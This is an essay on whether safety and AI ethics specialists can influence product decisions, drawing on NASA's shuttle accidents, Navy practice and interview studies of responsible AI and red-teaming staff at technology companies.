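This time NASA had safety staff in the relevant meetings, but they were "largely silent", according to the board. On paper, the headquarters safety office had considerable power because it signed the certificate of flight readiness before each mission, which resembles a sign-off right, the fourth step on the scale. But the safety organisation lacked the resources to do its own detailed analysis, so it could either approve the programme's analysis without checking it properly or argue in a committee against people who almost always had more information. A task force had warned in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

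A division chief at NASA's Johnson Space Center ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch. He was also the shuttle programme's safety manager, so he had to assess his own work. An AI safety team would be in a similar position if it had to approve each model but depended on the product team for the computing time to test it.

### An authority over requirements and waivers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. It alone could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement.

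Control over waivers would have given an independent technical authority a say long before launch day. NASA had originally required that the fuel tank shed almost no debris, but over the years managers came to treat foam strikes as a routine repair issue rather than a violation of that requirement. The shuttle programme would have had to fix the foam or ask the authority for permission to keep flying with it. Of the 4,222 hazards NASA listed that could destroy the shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

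The board took the idea partly from the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy started a certification programme called SUBSAFE. Its managers cannot change a safety requirement without approval from both the organisation that owns it and a separate one that checks compliance. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme also keeps control of technical requirements away from the managers who worry about cost and schedule. By 2003 it had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

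The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, was another model. The board reported that 2.9% of launches failed when the corporation was involved, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

These comparisons do not show how much the separation of powers contributed. The Navy also trained people relentlessly and had steadier budgets, and a reactor differs from a shuttle. Commercial companies may have been flying newer or riskier rockets. The board also chose organisations with good records, and did not look for any that had independent authorities and still had accidents. But two NASA accidents do show the harm that can follow when managers decide for themselves which problems are acceptable.

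In 2003 NASA opened an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests. In 2005 it made the chief engineer its independent technical authority, and engineers across the agency controlled particular requirements on his behalf. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that year, later moved much of this authority to engineering directors at the field centres. They could take a disagreement with a programme manager as far as the administrator.

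In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency had redesigned more of the foam on the shuttle's tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

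Scolese and O'Connor had influence, but Griffin could overrule them. Hospital officials, by contrast, cannot overrule a research review board that has rejected a study. Even so, the process was much better than in 2003, because the objections reached the top of the agency before launch and Griffin had to accept the risk openly.

Discovery's safe return does not prove that he was right, and the 22 safe shuttle flights after Columbia are weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 without a loss. It had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so the reforms were not the only change that could have made the flights safer.

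### Who safety specialists should report to

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, reached a similar conclusion from the explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. He argued that BP's decentralised structure had contributed to a "blindness to major risk". In such a structure, an engineer's warning that a refinery unit is unsafe may have to pass through the plant manager and the head of a business division before it reaches the chief executive. Both have commercial targets and may decide that the warning is exaggerated. The chief executive may then receive a reassuring summary or hear nothing.

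Hopkins's remedy was a separate line of technical and safety specialists that runs up to the chief executive. He told Safety Solutions, a trade publication, that a company serious about safety needs a chief risk officer with the power to set and impose its way of working. Hopkins thought safety campaigns to change employees' attitudes were popular with companies partly because they don't challenge the organisation's structure. In a 2019 book, he argued that structure largely determines culture, according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019). Employees will learn to report bad news if their boss listens to it, but a poster about speaking up is unlikely to have the same effect.

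Balu's Australian National University thesis, *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, examined how Hopkins's idea worked in practice. It drew on the views and experiences of 30 professionals from nine Australian resources companies. They typically could not fulfil their responsibilities within the roles their companies had given them, so they challenged the limits of those roles or worked around them. This supported Hopkins's view that structure affects whether vital technical details reach the people who need them.

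But Balu found that structure only partly determined a safety specialist's influence. Support from leaders, the company's management systems and the specialist's personal credibility could each strengthen or weaken it. Companies widely expected safety specialists to be persuasive, and the specialists accepted that they were unlikely to get much formal authority. A chief executive who can create an independent reporting line can also remove it, for example by moving an AI safety team under a different executive.

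The thesis measured influence as the specialists saw it, so it cannot show whether an independent reporting line prevents accidents. One American construction study offers more direct evidence. Projects where the safety professional reported to the site manager had a higher accident rate, on average, than those where they reported to a senior safety manager or head office. But better-run companies may be more likely to choose the independent arrangement, which could explain the difference, and the Safety and Health Innovation Network found very little other evidence about reporting lines in construction.

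### When managers leave safety to the specialists

A strong safety department can backfire if it makes other managers feel less responsible for safety. Hale wrote in 1995 that a safety officer who takes over a busy manager's safety tasks lets the manager pay less attention to them, until the manager regards safety as "someone else's job". An officer who instead polices the manager may start assigning blame, while the manager becomes evasive. An international network of safety associations kept the title "safety manager" out of its guide to the profession to avoid suggesting that operational managers could hand over their responsibility.

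NASA's policy before the Columbia accident had much the same rationale. Headquarters said what safety programmes must do and let managers decide how to do it, because it considered safety the managers' responsibility. The manager responsible for the shuttle's overall safety had a safety staff of one. Shuttle managers were convinced that the foam did not endanger the flight, and feeling more responsible would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

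The objection is strongest when a safety department does the managers' safety work for them. It is weaker against a technical authority, which can leave that work to managers while stopping them from relaxing the requirements. The Navy's fleet, for example, operates and maintains its own reactors but must stay within limits that an independent division sets. An AI company could similarly make a product team responsible for getting a model to refuse dangerous requests, and have a separate team set the pass mark and decide on exceptions.

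Independence can also leave specialists too far from the work to know what is happening or to give advice before a decision. Specialists who report to the local manager are closer to the work, but they may be less willing to embarrass their boss and can end up doing paperwork that protects the manager more than the workers. The Navy's reactor programme handles this partly by rotating senior headquarters staff through field jobs.

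## What stands between these workers and product decisions?

Product teams tend to consult responsible AI staff when a product is nearly finished, much as safety officers often learn about a new machine only after their company has bought it. Interview studies from 2019 to 2023 describe three main obstacles: companies put launches first, the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure, and reorganisations separate ethics staff from the colleagues they rely on. Research from 2025 describes more formal reviews, but late consultation and pressure to launch have continued.

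### Three beliefs that worked against ethics staff

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) is an early account based on fieldwork, company documents and interviews with 17 people at well-known technology companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and a base in California. Fifteen of the 17 were team leaders or senior specialists whose jobs included ethics. The researchers called them "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, a project's owner is responsible for it across departments, even if other people do much of the work. Three beliefs common in Silicon Valley made their job harder.

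One obstacle is meritocracy, the belief that successful people owe their position to ability and can apply that ability to any problem. It makes the engineer who built a system the judge of whether a predicted harm is realistic. The engineer may be right that the harm is technically impossible, but may know little about the people the system affects. Meritocracy also makes it easier to ignore lawmakers who get a technical detail wrong, and to blame a failure on one employee instead of the company.

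Ethics owners also encountered technological solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix. A management consultant told the researchers that a company would have no issue with its AI if it had good data and had checked for fairness. On this view, a biased system for ranking job applicants needs better data, and nobody asks whether a machine should rank applicants. Moss later objected, in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), that many of technology's most persistent social harms come from products that "work exactly as intended".

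The last belief was market fundamentalism, which holds that the market will sort good ideas from bad ones. Ethics owners felt they could propose only changes that did not hurt profits. One research leader's description matches the bottom step of the five-step scale: if staff saw an ethics process as a roadblock with no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

Some of this may be competitive pressure rather than belief. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company that followed rules its rivals ignored would be at a disadvantage. A persuasive ethicist could correct that view if it was mistaken, but if rivals really would have taken the customers, only a rule that bound every company would have helped. The interviews cannot show which was true, because an executive would probably say the same thing in either case.

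The study also compared technology companies with NASA before the Challenger accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had shown that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures and still came to accept more and more evidence of danger as normal. NASA at least knew which losses it would not tolerate, such as a crew or a spacecraft. Technology companies had no such boundary, so their ethics procedures could make small failures seem normal too.

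Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, used interviews and observation to describe six tensions in the job. For example, ethics owners found it easier to argue for a change that limited harm than for one that benefited users. They were also supposed to understand a product's effects on everyone, but had information only about the company's users. A doorbell camera company may have no record of what a neighbour filmed every day thinks, because that neighbour is not a customer. Moss and Metcalf concluded that ethics owners could not remove such tensions and so had to work around them.

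### What staff had in 2019 and what they wanted

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Most were in the United States. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The researchers divided the responses into common practice, emerging practice and the future interviewees hoped for.

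| Question | Common in 2019 | Emerging in 2019 | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After bad publicity or pressure from regulators | Before release, through its own reviews | Early enough to foresee the problem |
| How does it measure success? | By revenue, clicks and similar figures | With some measures designed for responsible AI | By effects on society as well |
| Who is responsible? | Often nobody in particular | Several teams, with a way to escalate problems | Every product team, with a review before new features go out |
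| How does it settle ethical conflicts? | Individuals use their own judgement | Rigid targets discourage people from dealing with them | Leaders apply the company's stated values |

Some companies depended on the goodwill of volunteers. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. Some volunteers risked their chances of promotion to do this, and many did not know how to present the work in their performance reviews.

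Most interviewees hoped for a compulsory review before release, which would put them on the second step of the scale or higher. Some participants at a later workshop, where the researchers presented early findings, went further and proposed giving people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, a veto that no other consideration could override. These participants were a self-selected group who already cared about responsible AI, and they were discussing an imaginary company. Their proposal shows what such people thought they lacked, but it is not evidence that a company could work that way.

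### Launches come first

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the 2023 study that called these staff "ethics entrepreneurs", gives the fullest account of how the obstacles work. Of its 25 interviewees, 21 had a connection with AI ethics and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, but did not watch product teams at work.

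According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product managers then divide up the time and money available before launch. A fairness test needs both, since someone may have to collect new data, relabel old data or spend days checking results. If executives have set nothing aside for this, the ethics specialist has to ask the product manager to fund it from the project's budget, and the manager may agree that fairness matters but still say there is no time.

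The later a product team consults a specialist, the harder the advice is to follow. While a team is still planning a system to rank job applicants, changing the data or dropping the ranking may take one meeting. A week before launch, the same change could mean discarding months of work. Product teams often consulted the specialists after training a model but before releasing it, so reasonable advice looked like obstruction. Several interviewees recalled a case in which the right answer was to avoid using AI for a feature at all, which is very hard for a team to accept after building it.

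A former engineer called Morgan (the study changed all names) said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. A director called Siva, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva also said that a small team could not audit every product. He was right about the workload, but that is a reason to review the riskiest products first rather than skip the reviews.

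A few interviewees described a better process at their companies, which required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to sign off on it. The interviewees mostly liked this process, and it shows that a company can hold product teams to a review if its leaders choose to.

### Ethics is hard to measure

Many technology companies organise their work around a "North Star" metric, a single figure such as the number of monthly users. Teams' targets come from this metric, and employees who help meet them are more likely to be promoted. An ethics specialist called Dave told the researchers that getting a chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics or fairness "would have just changed everything".

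Without such a metric, ethics staff had to justify their advice in terms of the existing one. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money by keeping people on its platform. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by letting harmful activity continue than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence strong enough to show this while he was there. A company can measure a fall in clicks within days, but harm in the outside world may take months to appear, and the company's data systems made that harm hard to trace.

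The company therefore carried on as before. NASA's managers had similarly asked engineers to prove that Columbia's wing was dangerous, even though they had no pictures of it. In both cases, the outcome depended on who had to prove their case. If the company had required proof that a feature was safe, the same lack of data would have delayed the feature.

Companies can reject ethics advice even when following it would save them money. Suppose delaying a product costs $200,000, and launching on time carries a 2% chance of a scandal costing $20 million. The expected cost of the scandal is $400,000, so the company should delay. But the product manager can put the $200,000 in a quarterly forecast, while the 2% is a guess. If the company launches on time, there is a 98% chance that no scandal will follow and the specialist will seem to have worried needlessly. As Harvard Business Review's *The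 Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019) put it, "moral victories can look like punishment".

Engineers also complained, reasonably, that they had no clear standard to meet. When one interviewee recommended software for testing fairness, they asked him what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. A specialist who only says that a product should be fairer gives a busy team little to work with. But some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones.

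### Reorganisations break up relationships

Technology companies also reorganize their teams often. Many use Agile management, in which engineers work in small steps, release products quickly and change direction as needed. James said that managers treated the company's structure like its website, testing small changes to see whether the figures improved. He had three bosses during a three-month internship and lacked access to knowledge that would have kept him from repeating earlier projects.

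Reorganisations are particularly damaging for people who work by persuasion. Their influence depends on knowing which engineer will help and which manager will listen, so it may disappear when those people move, whereas a right to sign off on decisions belongs to a post and can survive a change of manager. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* has thin evidence for this, though. Several interviewees mentioned reorganisations, but the most detailed account came from one intern, and the researchers partly inferred the damage to relationships.

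A later study supports the inference. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at one large technology company about how they dealt with users' disabilities. One manager had found an accessibility expert to help her team, but lost the contact through a reorganisation and layoffs. A product manager with more than ten years' experience remembered central experts who held office hours, but could now find only tools and templates. A safety analyst said that a year earlier she could have named the right person to ask.

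Reorganisations also affect product teams that want advice. A manager who is willing to fix a problem may give up if nobody knows who can help.

### Who bears the risk

When a company requires a fairness review, reporting a fault is a routine part of the reviewer's job. Without that requirement, somebody has to decide to object, and colleagues can blame that person for the delay. Sam, an interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, said that loudly asking for more caution "was a risky thing to do" because the process had no place for it. Another interviewee, Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to become an unprotected whistleblower. He said that ethics staff might have to tell a team to cancel a product without being senior enough to make that decision.

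According to the study, the risk is greatest for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, thought the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. They may notice more problems and feel more obliged to speak, so they may take the risk more often and face more hostility when they do. Ayesha said some of the criticism she received reminded her of white supremacist posts online, but in her position she had to answer it diplomatically. Many interviewees also mentioned the departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, who is Black.

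These accounts make the argument plausible, but 25 interviews cannot show how much more often marginalised employees lose promotions or jobs. Dave, who also felt he had to leave, was a white man. A better test would compare the later careers of employees from different groups who raised similar objections.

Companies may also give the least powerful staff the hardest work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on accounts from 17 people in China of red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before users do. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. In another, the whole red team consisted of part-time interns. An e-commerce employee said that men who checked AI-generated pornography had complained of its effects and moved or left. She said managers gradually gave the work to women, whom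 they considered less likely to quit. She was one of only two women in the study, so her account may not be typical.

The work can be exhausting as well as risky. Red teamers told Ren and colleagues that most companies offered no formal psychological support, and some relied on coworkers instead. A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 also described stress. Some had left their organisations by the following October, but the researchers did not establish why.

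### What had changed by 2025

At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, new products had to meet both accessibility guidelines and a newer set of responsible AI guidelines. A central team usually reviewed products against the responsible AI guidelines, and only senior leaders could approve exceptions to either set. In 2019 most interviewees wanted something like this but didn't have it. This compares one large company with 19 other organisations, so it doesn't show how much the average company has changed.

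It was unclear which review guidelines applied if an image model portrayed disabled people as angry old men in wheelchairs. The accessibility guidelines covered matters such as captions but were not written for AI output, and responsible AI testing concentrated on race, gender and religion. Staff also had no clear rule for deciding which faults should stop a launch and which they should only mention. One safety analyst said she flagged a problem if it looked "extra bad to me".

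Sometimes the two sets of guidelines conflicted. One team wanted an AI system to describe images to blind users, but a safety filter blocked descriptions of pornography. Sighted users could see those images, so the filter gave blind users less access. Some years earlier, a researcher had wanted to study employees who used assistive technology. The approval process, which existed partly to protect such people, took so long that the team moved on to other priorities and never did the study.

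Generative AI has also made it harder to know who should fix a fault, because one team may build the underlying model and another the product that uses it. A data scientist whose team built such a product asked who was responsible if the model produced a skewed mix of people. A fairness specialist could persuade the product team that there was a problem and then find that the team had no power to change the model.

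Organisations still often consulted the Chinese red teamers late. Eleven said that organisations brought in red teams only after building the software, and four said that this sometimes happened just before release. One group working on weather-forecasting software paused the sensors that fed the AI system. Managers at first thought that the group's fake disaster reports might make good publicity, but they ordered the attacks to stop once they understood how serious the weakness was. Another red teamer's boss hinted by the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win.

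An organisation can also do safety work that falls short of its purpose, such as completing tests without finding much. Testers on a government project had to check whether the system would produce any of four to five thousand listed sensitive terms, so a harmful answer that used none of them could pass. An e-commerce engineer said their company aimed to be the second-worst in the industry on AI safety, because regulators would probably notice only the worst.

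The same pressures appear in *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation based mainly on interviews with nine practitioners. It found that organisations put speed ahead of ethical reflection and that many enforced their standards weakly. Deng and colleagues also found that employers' support was uneven.

### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews with ethics staff cannot show how common an obstacle is or why a manager rejected a particular piece of advice. What interviewers say can also shape the answers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* told participants of its interest in barriers and challenges, so it isn't surprising that they described some.

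The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Some of the missing stories may be worse than the ones the researchers heard, but a company is also likely to keep quiet about a product it cancelled after an ethics specialist objected. Metcalf and colleagues noted that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Secrecy could therefore make ethics staff look either more or less influential than they are.

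Those who do take part often want protection. Four interviewees in the 2023 study refused to let the researcher record them. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study in a small, specialised field, describes employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms, because readers might otherwise recognise the participants. This is fair to them, but it makes it hard to tell whether two studies interviewed the same people. Several studies also recruited participants through referrals, so the studies' agreement may be less independent than it looks.

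People who volunteer to discuss responsible AI are likely to care about it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) partly avoided this selection bias because its researchers observed meetings at one technology organisation in 2023, including eight project team meetings. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found a bigger problem, which was that staff felt responsible AI work had little to do with them and resisted it.

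That is less positive than the 2023 study, where ethics staff found most colleagues agreeable. Both could be true, because the staff in that study spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. Their impressions may therefore come mostly from the welcoming teams. A specialist who works with five willing teams and avoids five reluctant ones could honestly say that colleagues are helpful, even though half the company's products get no attention.

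The most important people missing from this research are product managers, who make many of the decisions. For the 2023 study, researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and six replied. Only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Even if those six had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with anything from under 1% to about 64% of product managers knowing of such a team. Rakova and colleagues interviewed six people in product management, but all of them worked on responsible AI. Moharana and colleagues interviewed five product managers at a company where the researchers also worked.

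A product manager might describe the same launch differently. The specialist may remember a team that ignored a warning, while the manager remembers a vague objection with no proposed fix. Researchers could compare both accounts with the company's dated records, which would show when the specialist saw the product, what the change would have cost and who rejected it.

### AI safety staff

Most of the people interviewed in these studies worked on fairness, ethics or accessibility, and the studies contain little about staff who test AI models for catastrophic risks. The red teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues are the closest comparison, but five were university researchers, and others tested products such as a virtual fitting room for clothes and make-up. More than half had under a year's experience.

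Pressure to launch probably affects safety staff too. Late testing may be harder for them to avoid, because a dangerous-capability researcher cannot fully test a model until it exists, while a fairness specialist can question a hiring product before anyone builds it. Safety work is easier to measure in one respect, since a capability test produces a score, but the company has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the consequences of ignoring a bad score.

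Reorganisations could similarly cut safety researchers off from the people who listen to them. The personal risk may be smaller for researchers whose skills rival companies want.

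## How do they get products changed without authority, and what does it cost?

Ethics staff who cannot order changes have to make them easy for product teams to accept. They start with personal contacts, turn what works into standard procedures, and argue that a change will keep the company out of legal trouble or improve the product. Some products change as a result, but mostly in ways the company already had reason to want.

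Ahlawat and colleagues give the fullest account of this work. Between February and July 2023, they conducted 26 interviews with engineers, researchers and product managers who worked on AI ethics at eight US companies. Three were social media companies and five mainly sold to other businesses. They did not interview lawyers or policy staff.

### From personal contacts to fixed procedures

New ethics teams usually had no product of their own. One interviewee's team had engineers, designers and product managers, but had to "go out and find the products to work with". A researcher on another new team spent much of their time getting to know product teams, and used what they heard in conversation to decide which systems to audit. The product teams that agreed to help often included someone already interested in fairness, so the products that got attention were not necessarily the riskiest.

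Ethics staff then looked for projects that would win support. They favoured popular products, because they could tell executives how many users had benefited. They also favoured models that fed many other systems, and made small repairs to obscure products, where they could try a new method without much risk.

The next step was to make cooperation less dependent on goodwill. Some ethics teams gave each product team a named contact, or agreed on a performance target that both teams had to meet. They also introduced pre-release reviews, which were optional at first. One interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Later, with support from senior leaders, some of these reviews became compulsory. This moved ethics staff from the first step of the five-step scale, where a product team may consult them, to the second, where it must. In the most developed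 procedures, there were several checkpoints, and named people approved each stage.

Reviewers also need documents. Ethics staff compiled lists of their company's models, recording each model's data, purpose and owner. Sometimes nobody understood a whole model any more because the people who built it had left. Under the more developed procedures, product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results before a release. Several interviewees said senior leaders read these closely and asked whether a team had picked only the flattering data. The ethics team could then ask for essential changes before the release and set later deadlines for the rest.

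Finally, ethics teams built tools that other people could use without their help. A team would develop a fairness measure for one product, check that it worked, and then add it to software that the whole company shared. One example was the A/B testing platform, which shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. An engineer testing a new version could then see its effect on fairness next to its effect on clicks.

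These measures involved compromises. Many companies lacked data on users' race or gender, so staff used language, region or postcode instead. One social media team measured how much the service varied between individual users, and expected that reducing this variation would also reduce differences between groups. But a company can reduce the variation within each group and leave the gap between groups as wide as before.

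### Explaining fairness and using other people's reviews

In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how employees in different roles work together on fairness. They held interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies who had done this work.

Much of the effort went into explanation, which the researchers called "bridging". Data scientists tended to examine a model's output, while designers and product managers knew more about what troubled users. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through realistic cases. A product manager added examples to the company's general guidelines to show what each guideline meant for software that detects the mood of a text.

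Another tactic, "piggybacking", was to attach fairness work to something the company already required. One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. Every product team already had to answer ten privacy questions before a launch. A teammate suggested adding fairness questions to them, and the data scientist won the privacy team's support. Employees from other teams then began to ask how they could work on fairness.

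The concern about racial bias had reached every product team, although the researchers did not report whether any product changed. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to fund fairness work properly. The arrangement may also be hard to copy, because everyone in the study who had used a privacy review this way worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a small company may have no such review.

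Staff also turned fairness into numbers. One product manager scored products from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those with no fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Such a score gives engineers the clear target they often ask for, but they can raise it by producing an analysis, whatever the result. Another product manager in the study said that figures from fairness software lost much of the nuance.

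People who did this work often got little credit for it. An engineer used her spare time to write a short course on fairness, which her company later gave to all new employees. Most employers ignored such efforts in annual evaluations. Colleagues also expected the work to end. When a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time.

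### Why products change less than procedures

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could explain in detail how they found and measured problems, but many knew little about how product teams made the final decision. Measuring a problem requires very little from a product team, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature.

One applied scientist worked at a company with clear ethics guidelines and a release procedure, but on joining a major launch heard that there were three months left and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist also described the release of a generative AI product, which may have been the same launch. The ethics team studied how people might misuse the product and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the function that handled them as an exciting one to sell. After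 some argument, it accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system but left that function unchanged.

The concern therefore passed through discovery, assessment and negotiation, and was rejected only at the decision stage. The ethics team had some influence, since the limits elsewhere may have prevented real harm, but the product shipped with the disputed risk.

The scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several other interviewees saw their job as providing information. This division of work makes sense if product managers are accountable for harm as well as for launching on time, but most of the managers' targets concerned the product.

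Ethics staff also lacked information. The same scientist had to write programs to collect a product's output because the product team had not provided a way to test what users would see. Some product teams kept release dates secret. When a problem became urgent, companies often chose a quick fix. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems.

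Bringing in ethics staff earlier would help, but they could spend much of their time reviewing systems that never launch, a drawback that complaints about late consultation tend to leave out. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies about what had made employers take responsible AI more seriously. One, who worked in finance, said that about 80% of the models people worked on never reached users. Another persuaded product teams to delay a launch by a fixed number of weeks and work on responsible AI in that time. The teams liked having a definite end date, but the agreement required them only to show effort, so a product could still launch with its faults unfixed.

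### The arguments that work

Legal risk was the most effective argument in the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, perhaps because regulators and fines seem less speculative than possible harm to users. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overcome "any amount of executive disgruntlement". Existing or expected laws had led some companies to dedicate whole teams to documenting models or making ad delivery fairer.

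In the surveys of safety officers, by contrast, managers rated citing rules among the least effective tactics. The AI ethics staff were judging their own methods, and they could call on a company lawyer, who probably has more influence than an adviser.

The other main argument was product quality. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people will lose customers, so a product manager has a reason to fix it without any discussion of ethics. Some interviewees used this argument as a tactic, while others believed that an ethical product was one that worked consistently well for each user.

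Staff could also point to scandals. All 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned fear of bad publicity, and several kept examples of other companies' failures ready for meetings. During a crisis, ethics staff could change products quickly, and a temporary measure sometimes led to lasting work. But one company was so worried about criticism from journalists that it avoided any responsible AI work the public might notice.

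A successful argument can change what the staff were trying to achieve. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees wanted a team to make its product more transparent. The team wanted as much data as possible, so the interviewee told them that people who understood the product would talk more and provide more data. Users may have got a clearer explanation, but anyone who hoped transparency would limit data collection got the opposite.

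### What minimum viable ethics leaves out

Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", echoing "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. They meant that ethics work goes ahead when it answers a legal risk, improves the product or deals with a crisis, and that other concerns rarely get far. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no near-term legal risk and fairness work would clearly hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

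Applying the two main arguments to particular harms gives a rough idea of what gets through.

| Harm | Legal argument | Quality argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring system ranks qualified women too low | Strong, because of discrimination law | Strong, because the employer misses good applicants | The team fixes it |
| A chatbot often gives false answers | Depends on the use | Strong | The team reduces the errors |
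| A product fails for a very small group | Strong only if the law protects the group | Weak, because the average hardly changes | The team postpones the repair |
| A popular function is easy to misuse | Weak unless a law covers the misuse | Weak, because customers want the function | The team limits other functions |
| A product puts its users' employees out of work | Usually weak | Works against the concern, since buyers want to save on wages | Nobody raises it |

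Small groups of users fare badly because product teams usually look at totals and averages. If a product with 100 million users fails completely for 10,000 of them, its overall success rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points. One engineer wanted to promote local community content on a social media platform, but the product team doubted that a "little sliver of content" would help meet its main goals.

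Arguing for a change on the grounds of product quality can also lead to the wrong fix. A company may block words for particular identities to stop its model from insulting people. Users then see fewer insults, but the model may also refuse to mention those people at all. In another case, executives wanted less political and civic content to make a platform more entertaining, and a team working on information integrity objected that some of this content had social value.

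Legal work can also crowd out other work. One interviewee, who had worked on transparency until the team moved to compliance, said the team was now doing the right thing for the company but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". An interviewee in the study by Wang and colleagues said that fairness and privacy were well known and got attention, while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were "murkier".

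AI safety staff may find the quality argument even less useful. A hiring system that marks down women is failing at its job, but a model that gives expert help to someone building a weapon is doing what the person asked. So safety staff have to argue from the severity of the harm, or from the law where one applies. They have an advantage when the danger is so great that a company would not want to be associated with it.

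The narrowing has causes besides commercial pressure. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* reports interviews with 14 people who worked on AI to combat human trafficking, including police, researchers and people in charities and business. One investigator put responsible AI into practice by labelling, auditing and validating data. These steps check whether the data are reliable, but not whether investigators should have collected them. Another interviewee pointed out that a company can reduce its own risk by avoiding a supplier that may use forced labour, without helping the supplier's workers. Both approaches suit the institutions that use them, even though everyone involved opposes trafficking.

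But one team in the same interviews took a broader view. It was building a screening tool for workers, and frontline staff supported collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. The team left out the photographs because it decided they could put workers at risk. The team belonged to a research institute, and one member said they had the "luxury of time".

### Colleagues who think it does not apply to them

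Making a procedure compulsory does not make people think about the harm it covers. At the organisation described in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, responsible AI staff provided training, templates and individual coaching. One data scientist skipped a template's section on fairness, and another team filled in the forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When researchers asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. The researchers suspected that news coverage had led people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and that people therefore ignored it when their project seemed to involve neither.

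The researchers then tested whether more vivid stories would help. They asked 29 practitioners to look for possible harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with two. Some got ordinary stories written by a language model, and others got stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of the vivid stories, an AI system postpones repairs to a lift because few people use it, and the disabled employee who depends on the lift gets trapped.

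The average time on the task rose from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes with the ordinary stories and from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes with the vivid ones. Participants who read the vivid stories found an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. Two months later, some of them reported practical changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people when collecting data.

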